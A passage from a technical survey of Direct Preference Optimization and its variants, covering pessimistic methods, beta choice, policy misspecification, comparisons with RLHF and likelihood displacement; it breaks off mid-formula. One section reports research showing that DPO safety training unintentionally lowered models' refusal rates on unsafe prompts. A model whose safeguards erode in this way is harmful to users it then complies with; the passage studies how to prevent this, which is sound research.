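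Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose that we can swap the maximum and the minimum. The best policy for a fixed reward is then the one from DPO's derivation, and substituting it leaves the problem of minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

The new term trains the policy to keep producing the reference policy's responses, and it requires no fresh samples from the policy being trained. In the three-response example, the average log probability in this term is about −0.8 for the policy near the reference and −3.1 for the one far from it, so even a small weight favours the near policy. The term also makes the optimal gap finite when labels are one-sided, because the penalty grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. This benefit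 is lost if the supervised term includes only preferred responses, as in some of the methods that Agarwal and colleagues list.

Huang and colleagues object that the maximum and the minimum can be swapped only under conditions such as a convex class of rewards, meaning that any weighted average of two rewards in the class is also in the class. The rewards that a neural network can represent don't generally have this property. In the four-response example, the correct and mistaken policies are identical except that the probabilities of the two rare responses are exchanged. The reference gives those two responses the same probability, so the supervised term has the same value for both policies and can't prevent the mistake. The objection invalidates the general guarantee, but the example has only two possible rewards and breaks the tie in the worst way, so it doesn't show that the supervised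 term is ineffective in practice.

### Pessimism from explicit uncertainty

Other methods estimate how uncertain each reward is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed a pessimistic method in 2023, described by Huang and colleagues, for rewards and policies that are linear in known features. It evaluates each policy under the least favourable reward consistent with the data, and its error relative to a comparison policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. This guarantee doesn't apply to a full language model, whose features change during training.

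Fisch and colleagues instead train the policy with a squared error so that its implicit reward differences match those of an explicit reward model. If the reward model scores $y_1$ higher by 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap between the two responses' policy-to-reference log-ratios is 20, a finite value even if the pair's only label favours $y_1$. To allow for errors in the reward model, the pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and assumes that at least one is a reasonable approximation. Training several reward models gives up some of DPO's simplicity, and the targets are only accurate if those models generalise well.

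Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, needs no reward model. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each, using a DPO loss that requires a slightly smaller gap for the same win rate. It then generates each response with probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member of the ensemble gives it, after a correction that puts the members on a common scale. For example, if two members give two responses probabilities of (0.3, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.1) and no correction is needed, the lowest values are 0.3 and 0.1, which normalise to a combined policy of (0.75, 0.25).

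PEPO can sample from this policy without calculating the normaliser. It draws a response from one member, then accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the member it was drawn from. In the example, PEPO accepts 40% of draws, and it rejects more when the members disagree more strongly. A faster version approximates this rule token by token.

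PEPO's main advantage over χPO is that it can be used without knowing which model wrote the data. Its guarantee depends on the coverage of one policy, but the proof treats every prompt and response separately, with no generalisation between them. The correction also uses other subsets' responses to the same prompt, which are unavailable if each prompt has only one pair. The paper reports consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on Yi-34B.

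Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, adjust a DPO policy after training. They subtract an uncertainty $\kappa(x,y)$ from each estimated reward, which gives

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, an uncertainty of $\kappa = 0.5$ multiplies a response's probability by about 0.007 before normalisation. The method calculates $\kappa$ from a graph that links responses people have compared, so a response with few or indirect comparisons gets a larger penalty. In a small gridworld, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut constraint violations by 73%.

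The evidence for language models is much weaker. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, preference accuracy stayed at 58% (confidence interval 48% to 67%). The gap in log probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to as much as 23.05, which isn't evidence of greater caution. This test also replaced the graph with an ambiguity score based on the model's own probabilities. If that score is the same for every response to a prompt, normalisation cancels it and the policy doesn't change.

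### What the shape of the loss changes

Agarwal and colleagues analyse DPO, IPO and related methods as ways of minimising a loss on a fixed dataset, without relying on DPO's derivation. Their bound on the learned policy's error depends on how well the data cover the responses and on the curvature of the loss. DPO's logistic loss is nearly flat when the implicit reward gap between two responses is large. If the true probability that one response is preferred is 50%, overestimating the gap by 1 adds 0.12 to the expected loss, but if it is 99%, the same error adds only 0.0037. A policy can therefore have nearly the lowest possible loss and still misjudge the gap badly on the most one-sided pairs. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so an error of a given size adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the true preference.

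In their summarisation experiments, IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, as the theory suggested. Removing the reference policy from the loss made results slightly but consistently worse. However, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) cites earlier results in which DPO and IPO had a similar trade-off between performance and KL divergence. The advantage of the squared loss may therefore depend on the task and tuning, and neither loss makes up for poor coverage.

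DPO, IPO and many related methods have a further problem because they apply the same $\beta$ to every prompt. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that if such a method improves the policy where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse where the reference is already optimal. For example, suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses, and people prefer the first response 73.1% of the time. The ideal policy matches this proportion. The reference gives the first response a probability of 50% on one prompt and 73.1% on the other. DPO at $\beta = 1$ raises the 50% to the ideal 73.1%, but it also raises the 73.1% to 88.1%.

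This is a failure if the policy is meant to reflect the range of people's preferences, since 88.1% is too high for that. If the aim is a high average reward, the change is an improvement, and exact RLHF would make it too. Lowering $\beta$ moves DPO further from proportional preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first response would get over 99.99% on both prompts. Hu and colleagues propose losses with explicit regularisers that preserve the reference policy where it is already optimal, and they report higher win rates than for DPO-based methods.

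### Choosing β and the loss

One epoch of DPO is a reasonable baseline, especially if several people have labelled each pair and the dataset keeps every label. With one label per pair and longer training, IPO is safer because its target is finite. The label-noise term in Jian and Yang's TPO also gives a finite target, but the developer has to estimate the share of wrong labels.

If the main concern is responses missing from the data, the choice depends on where the data came from. χPO suits data from the reference policy, and a supervised term on the reference's own responses is a simpler alternative. PEPO's assumptions fit better when the data came from unknown models. Developers who have the compute to sample during training can also penalise KL divergence on fresh responses, as HyPO does.

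No value of $\beta$ suits every model. Pan and colleagues used 0.005 successfully in the first DPO run of a Qwen 7B model, but the same value reduced Huang and colleagues' Pythia model to a 14.7% win rate after one epoch. A practical search might cover 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, each with one and two epochs, since more training can have much the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. Each loss needs its own search, because the same $\beta$ allows much larger gaps under DPO than under IPO. Judges should then compare fresh responses from the trained models, ideally at similar KL divergence from the reference. The PEPO paper warns against relying on validation loss, which is only a loose proxy for the quality of generated text.

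When regularisation is too weak, a second epoch often makes responses worse while the training loss keeps falling. Another warning sign is an implicit reward gap much larger than repeated labels would justify. If 90% of annotators prefer one response, DPO's gap for that pair should be about 2.2, so a gap of 8 suggests that the model has memorised a single label. With IPO, the equivalent sign is that nearly every training pair has reached the target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ while held-out pairs have much smaller gaps.

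When $\beta$ is too high, the model's responses barely differ from the reference's, judges prefer them over the reference's only about half the time, and quality keeps improving as $\beta$ falls. Developers can't detect this problem from the implicit reward, because at DPO's optimum it matches the labels whatever the value of $\beta$. If the implicit reward gaps are also much smaller than repeated labels imply, the more likely causes are too little training or too low a learning rate, which the developer should fix before lowering $\beta$.

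## Checking whether the model can represent the optimal policy

A good choice of $\beta$ and loss doesn't help if no setting of the network's parameters produces the optimal policy for that loss. Training then produces a compromise that depends on which responses appear most often in the dataset's comparisons.

### When probabilities can't move separately

The closed-form optimum in DPO's derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

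Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an extreme example with three responses and one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1).$$

The reference policy has $\theta = 0$ and is therefore uniform. Changing $\theta$ to raise the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 lowers the probability of response 2 relative to response 3 by the same factor, so the product of the first two probabilities always equals the square of the third. With true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and $\beta = 2$, the closed-form optimum is about (0.31, 0.51, 0.19). No value of $\theta$ produces this optimum, because its first two probabilities don't multiply to the square of the third.

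The implicit rewards have the same restriction. Up to a shift shared by all responses, they are $(\beta\theta, -\beta\theta, 0)$, so responses 1 and 2 must lie at equal distances on either side of response 3, even though both are truly better than it.

### A projection weighted by the comparisons

Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that labels are unlimited. Let $n(y_1,y_2)$ be the number of comparisons between two responses, $p^*$ the true probability that $y_1$ wins, and $\hat p_\theta$ the policy's prediction. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO minimises

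$$\sum_{\{y_1,y_2\}} n(y_1,y_2)\left[p^*\log\frac{p^*}{\hat p_\theta} + (1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-\hat p_\theta}\right].$$

They describe this as a projection. Among the rewards that the policy class can express, DPO picks the one nearest to the true reward, and pairs that are compared more often have more weight in the distance. The number of comparisons for each pair therefore affects which reward DPO picks when the policy class can't express the true one.

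In the example, DPO can match a pair's reward gap exactly if the dataset contains only that kind of pair. The implicit reward of response 1 exceeds that of response 3 by $2\theta$ and that of response 2 by $4\theta$. The true gaps are 1 and −1, respectively, so comparing only responses 1 and 3 gives $\theta = 0.5$, and comparing only 1 and 2 gives $\theta = -0.25$.

| Policy, with β = 2 | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
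|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| DPO, comparing only 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.722 |
| DPO, comparing only 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.052 |
| DPO, comparing only 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.888 |
| DPO, comparing all pairs equally | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.048 |
| Best one-parameter policy | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 | 1.055 |

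When the data compares only responses 1 and 3, DPO makes the policy worse, even with accurate, unlimited data and the lowest possible loss. The trained policy is less likely to give the best response than before, and it implies that response 1 beats response 2 in 88% of comparisons, when the true figure is 27%. This reversal is more severe than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability but the rejected one loses more. When the data compares only responses 2 and 3, the expected reward rises, but the policy moves so far from the reference policy that the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

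### What RLHF does with the same policy

RLHF with the correct reward searches over $\theta$ for the highest value of the objective, so exact optimisation can't leave it below the reference. Gopalan and colleagues approximate its solution near the reference by treating the expected reward as linear in the parameters and the KL penalty as quadratic. For a single prompt, let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ at the reference parameters $\theta_0$, and let $F$ be the average of $g(y)g(y)^\top$ under the reference policy. Then

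$$\theta_{\text{RLHF}} \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*(y)\, g(y)\big].$$

In the example, $g$ is 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses, so $F = 2/3$ and the expectation is $-1/3$. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives $\theta = -0.25$, which matches DPO trained only on responses 1 and 2. The exact optimum is −0.33. The approximation gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives −0.5, about half the exact value.

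Regressing the reward on $g$ by least squares, with the reference policy as weights, and dividing the result by $\beta$ gives the same formula. When reward gaps are small, the DPO loss is close to a squared error in those gaps, so DPO trained on pairs sampled from the reference solves nearly the same regression. A uniform reference would produce all three kinds of pair equally often, and DPO would then give −0.21, close to the local RLHF solution. DPO does badly in this example only when the dataset contains some kinds of pair much more often than others.

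### Why good coverage doesn't prevent the failure

The uniform reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage in the example is excellent. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes both global coverage and an implicit reward that is accurate on the reference policy's responses.

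No one-parameter policy can satisfy that assumption with a small error. Even with the most favourable shift, the mean squared error of the implicit reward is at least 0.5, and after training on responses 1 and 3 it is 2. The theorem multiplies the square root of this error by the coverage constant, 3, which gives more than 2 in both cases. The rewards differ by at most 2 anyway, so the guarantee adds no information.

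Gopalan and colleagues also question the counterexample that Song's group used to show that coverage is necessary. The counterexample contains a bad policy that meets the accuracy assumption, but it does not show that DPO would ever choose that policy. In the one-parameter example, by contrast, the bad policy is the one that minimises the loss.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy from the same paper, adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward during training. Its purpose is to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. The numbers must satisfy

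$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\, g(y)\big] = 0.$$

By the formula for the local RLHF solution, adding such a $\delta$ to the reward wouldn't change that solution. In the example the condition requires $\delta$ to be equal for responses 1 and 2. The true reward then splits into two parts:

$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0).$$

The implicit reward at $\theta = -0.25$ gives the first part and $\delta$ gives the second, so AuxDPO can fit every comparison without distorting $\theta$.

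AuxDPO still needs data that determine the split between $\theta$ and $\delta$. If the data compare only responses 1 and 3, every value of $\theta$ fits equally well with a suitable $\delta$, so AuxDPO doesn't repair the most extreme case. Gopalan and colleagues tested a less extreme one, with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair. DPO lowered the expected reward to 0.90, and AuxDPO raised it to 1.20. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached 1.17 and AuxDPO 1.20. These results use $\beta = 1$, where the exact RLHF policy would reach about 1.42, so AuxDPO found the local solution rather than the true optimum.

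For a language model, AuxDPO trains one extra number (an entry of $\delta$) for each response in a comparison. A large network has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients will usually be linearly independent. In that case, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint exactly, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation for large models avoids this by penalising violations within each batch instead of enforcing the constraint. A further term rewards nonzero values of $\delta$, up to a cap of 1. This implementation therefore differs from the method that the theory covers, so its results have to be judged without the theory's support.

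One of the two measures in the language-model experiments was whether the trained policy gave the preferred one of two supplied responses a higher probability than the rejected one. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs, Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback improved on its base model by 14.3% with DPO and 32.4% with AuxDPO. Qwen3 0.6B got 8.2% worse with DPO and 18.4% better with AuxDPO. IPO beat AuxDPO in at least one setting, with Llama 3.2 1B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

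The other measure was accuracy on MMLU-Pro when Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers. The base model got 25.4% right. The comparison includes DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises decreases in the preferred response's probability.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

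The generated answers are better evidence than the rankings. But none of these experiments included RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF solution. The extra numbers might help in some other way, for example by reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs. AuxDPO used almost three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

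### Which model class falls short

In RLHF, the reward model class and the policy class can each be too restrictive. Shi and colleagues compare the methods for each combination, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They also consider online DPO, which collects labels on new pairs drawn from a distribution that can depend on the current policy.

| Reward model contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimum | Result |
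|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No, and both classes express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class expresses more rewards than the other | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

Their main example is equivalent to the one-parameter policy above, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If the data compare all pairs equally, the evidence for raising response 1 cancels the evidence for raising response 2, and DPO stays at the reference for every $\beta$. RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ puts nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses and scores 0.89 on the objective, against 0.67 for the reference. This advantage disappears if $\beta$ is above one third, because RLHF then stays at the reference too.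 The local RLHF solution is also $\theta = 0$ at any $\beta$, so AuxDPO would have nothing to correct.

Restricting the reward model instead of the policy reverses the result. Suppose the policy can take any form, but the reward model can express only rewards of the form $(u, -u, 0)$, up to an additive constant. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three responses, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and finds the optimal policy.

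When the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward to the same data and so reach the same policy. Online DPO can do better by collecting comparisons of responses the current policy is likely to produce. Shi and colleagues show this numerically but don't prove it, and their RLHF baseline keeps its original reward model. RLHF could also collect new labels, so the result is better evidence for fresh data than for DPO. Online data don't always help. In another numerical example, with a correct reward model and a restricted policy, online DPO converged to the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's.

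A more flexible reward model isn't always better when the policy is also restricted. In one construction, the best-fitting reward model doubles the true differences in reward. RLHF then moves the policy further than the true reward justifies, and DPO performs better.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weakened, and worse when only the reward model was. RLHF also did worse when both were weakened, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy.

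They also cite the original DPO paper's experiment on film reviews, where DPO beat PPO, as a case of a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward.

### Why a policy can need more data

Even if both classes are large enough, the policy may have more to learn. A reward model has to score a finished response, but a language model chooses one token at a time, so it must anticipate how the response will continue. At the optimum, it multiplies the reference probability of each next token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and normalises. For an unfinished response,

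$$q^* = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{completions} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose a token can lead to two completions with rewards 0 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. If the reference model gives them equal probability, $q^*$ is 1.43. If it gives the worse one 90% probability, $q^*$ is 0.49, even with the same rewards. The policy's target therefore depends on both the rewards and the reference model's probabilities.

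Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task where this affects how many comparisons are needed. The reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but the corresponding policy depends on many more. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that takes advantage of the fact that few features matter has a mean squared error at most on the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, ignoring minor factors. DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$.

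These bounds show an advantage for RLHF only while $n$ is small. Ignoring constants, they cross at about 29,000 comparisons when $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$. Beyond that point DPO's lower bound is smaller than RLHF's upper bound, so the theorem no longer shows that RLHF does better. The result also relies on an estimator that favours sparse solutions, which standard reward-model training doesn't use. In the accompanying experiment, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models did outperform DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

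### What the statistical guarantees cover

Many guarantees for DPO-like methods assume that the policy class is large enough. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which studies a variant that also uses ratings, is one example. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead bound the damage from limited capacity, from preferences that don't fit Bradley-Terry, and from limited data. They measure how far the trained policy's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor of the labels could achieve:

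$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \text{capacity error} + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the average squared sum of the true log-odds around a loop of three randomly sampled responses. It is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. In the earlier three-way cycle, if all three responses are equally common, $\mathcal{I}$ is about 0.96 and this term contributes 0.040 to the bound. The best possible reward has an actual excess loss of 0.038, so the bound is nearly tight here, and a larger network wouldn't reduce the loss further.

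The capacity error shrinks as the network grows, but the guaranteed rate is far too slow to be useful. If the prompt and response together have 1,000 numerical features, halving this term requires the product of depth and width to grow by a factor of about $10^{75}$, even under the most favourable smoothness the theorem considers. The theorem also describes a network that scores whole responses and reweights the reference policy by those scores, whereas a language model assigns probabilities token by token.

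Wills and colleagues convert the bound into a guarantee on the policy's accuracy, which is how often it raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points. They state that the guarantee doesn't mean the policy generates better responses. In the one-parameter example, for instance, training only on responses 1 and 3 leaves the policy with no excess loss and the best possible accuracy on such pairs, but its expected reward falls to 0.88.

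### How much this matters for large networks

These examples prove that restricted policies can fail, but they don't show how often large language models fail this way. A network with billions of trainable parameters can usually fit every comparison in a dataset of ordinary size, so it rarely has to fit one training pair worse to fit another better. Its shared parameters matter more for responses that nobody compared, so their effects are hard to separate from those of poor coverage.

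The risk is greater when a developer trains only a small adapter or a few layers. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of the network they trained and found that accuracy generally rose with that share, but improved little beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was substantial when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it, which fits their explanation. However, its advantage was also larger on unfamiliar datasets than on held-out data from the training source, which a lack of capacity doesn't obviously explain.

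Their general analysis assumes a large $\beta$, but developers often use 0.1 or less. The preference reversal in the three-response example doesn't require a large $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, training only on responses 1 and 3 makes the policy give response 1 almost every time. For a real network with such a small $\beta$, though, the local formula may poorly predict what RLHF would do.

### Testing sensitivity by reweighting pairs

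The weights of the comparisons affect DPO's optimum only when one of its assumptions fails, so developers can test the policy class by changing the weights. They divide the pairs into groups that might compete for the same parameters, such as different tasks or pairs of source models. They then train one model with the original weights and others with one group weighted, say, four times as much. Every pair should keep some weight so that the set of compared responses stays the same, and the average weight should stay at 1 so that the training steps remain comparable.

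Each run needs to be repeated with several random seeds. Developers can then compare the weightings by their predicted win rates on held-out pairs from every group and on labelled pairs sampled from the reference policy, and by the judged quality of fresh responses. The pairs from the reference policy are important because a policy can predict preferences in the training distribution perfectly while reversing others, as with responses 1 and 3. A difference between weightings that clearly exceeds the variation between seeds is a warning sign. Gopalan and colleagues varied the pair counts only in their three-response example, so there is no established threshold for a language model.

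Sensitivity can have causes other than the policy class. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO with an unrestricted policy has exactly one optimum for a given set of preferences and sampling distribution. But if the preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, that optimum can change with the sampling distribution, as it did in the three-way cycle. With one label per pair, giving a group more weight can also have an effect similar to training on it for longer.

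Synthetic labels remove both complications. The developer scores the existing responses with a fixed reward model, converts each score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability, and trains on these probabilities instead of single winners. A single reward function then fits the labels by construction, and every pair has a finite target gap. If the result still depends on the weights, the developer can repeat the test with a larger adapter or more trainable layers, training each run until the loss stops improving. If the weights matter less as capacity grows, this suggests that the original policy class was too limited to represent the optimal policy.

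In that case, the most direct remedy is to train more parameters. If memory doesn't allow it, the developer can weight the pairs to resemble the reference policy's outputs, which brings DPO closer to the local RLHF solution. Optimising the restricted policy against an explicit reward model is safer if that model predicts held-out preferences well in every group.

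## Monitoring probabilities and quality during training

The last few sections mostly concerned the policy that minimizes the loss. In practice, developers take a limited number of gradient steps and keep one of the checkpoints, and the training loss is a poor basis for choosing among them.

### How the loss can improve while both probabilities fall

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training changes one pair as follows.

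| | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the preferred response | −50 | −60 |
| Log probability of the rejected response | −52 | −80 |
| Gap between implicit rewards | 0 | 1.8 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.153 |

The preferred response is now $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less likely, but the loss is much lower because the rejected response's probability has fallen by a much larger factor.

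Other responses must gain whatever probability these two lose. The pair had a total probability of only about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the effect on the model's behavior depends on how many similar responses fell with it. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and each loses 0.1 in log probability, a typical token falls from 61% to 55%. Alternative wordings gain the difference, and the model may still give much the same answer. But if the whole fall is in the first token, and that token started at 90%, it drops to 0.004% and nearly all of the model's responses begin some other way. If that token was the start of a refusal, the model may now comply with the request.

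### Why similar responses cause displacement

If every response had its own logit, gradient descent on a single pair would always raise the preferred response's probability. Likelihood displacement on a single pair therefore comes from shared parameters. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, explain how this happens even with one-token responses. A language model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding, and gives each token $z$ the logit $W_z \cdot h$, where $W_z$ is a vector for that token. To prefer $y_w$ over $y_l$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The logit of every token then changes in proportion to

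$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}).$$

For example, suppose the vectors have a single coordinate measuring agreement, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The three tokens start with equal probability, and the developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is $-1 - (-2) = 1$, so training increases $h$. Once $h$ has risen by 1, "No" has fallen from 33% to 11%, "Never" has fallen to 4%, and "Yes" has risen to 84%. The model has learned the preference, since "No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never".

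Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, and then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
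|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "Yes" with other capitals or spacing |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a space before it |

Displacement is benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Earlier work had blamed limited capacity, long responses, interactions between training pairs or initial fine-tuning. These may make displacement worse, but they can't be necessary, because displacement occurred even when training used one prompt and one-token responses, and in models without initial fine-tuning. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

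### A similarity score for choosing pairs

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let $S(y)$ be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of $y$. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = S(y_w) \cdot S(y_l) - \|S(y_w)\|^2.$$

A higher score means the responses are more similar and displacement is likely to be worse. If $S(y_w) = (3, 0)$, a rejected response with $S(y_l) = (4, 1)$ gives a score of 3, while one with $S(y_l) = (1, 4)$ gives −6. The derivation treats the embeddings as free parameters and sets some coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, to 1, so the score is a heuristic with some theory behind it.

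To test it, Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred responses' log probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset. The raw score is usually higher when the rejected response is longer, so they used a length-normalised version when filtering data.

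The most serious case they found was in safety training meant only to make models refuse more often. They had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused often, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals and a reward model chose the winner. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

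Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented this, and keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding a supervised term to DPO stopped the decline too, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Most of the low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one compliant response, so a developer who already has those labels could try dropping pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses before computing any embeddings. Discarding 95% of a dataset is reasonable for a narrow goal like refusal, but it would lose too much useful data for general chat, where Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign.

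### The effect of very unlikely rejected responses

Displacement also results from how the softmax redistributes probability when training pushes down a token that is already rare. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the third appears in a rejected response. Lowering its log probability changes the three logits in proportion to 0.90, 0.09 and −0.99. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The most likely token has gained probability, while the second has lost about half of its own, although no label counted against it.

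*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why preferred responses lose probability late in DPO training. The effect gets stronger as rejected responses become less likely. Where the two responses share the same preceding text, the update from the preferred response cancels the effect, but after they diverge, nothing does. For models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model was already unlikely to write.

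Lowering the probability of rejected responses can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that, on data unlike the training set, raising the probability of preferred responses shapes the model's behaviour early in training, and lowering the probability of rejected ones shapes it later. The paper suggests that this later effect may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

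### Two accounts of gradient imbalance

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain falling probabilities by the derivatives of the loss:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}.$$

In the opening example, this ratio grows from about 7 to 485 million. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO therefore eventually only suppresses rejected responses, and that probability spreads to responses outside the data. In their toy model, with four prompts and ten responses, the probability of preferred responses rose at first and then fell, while that of unseen responses increased.

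However, the huge ratio comes mostly from measuring changes in probability instead of log probability. In the DPO gradient, the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have equal and opposite coefficients, which shrink as the implicit reward gap grows. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of the same scale. A milder imbalance remains because the gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. This gradient is about ten times larger for a token with a probability of 0.01 than for one with a probability of 0.9, which fits the squeezing effect.

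Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same ratio and propose Balanced-DPO, which multiplies the preferred response's log ratio by

$$\lambda_w = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l)}{\log \pi_\theta(y_w) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

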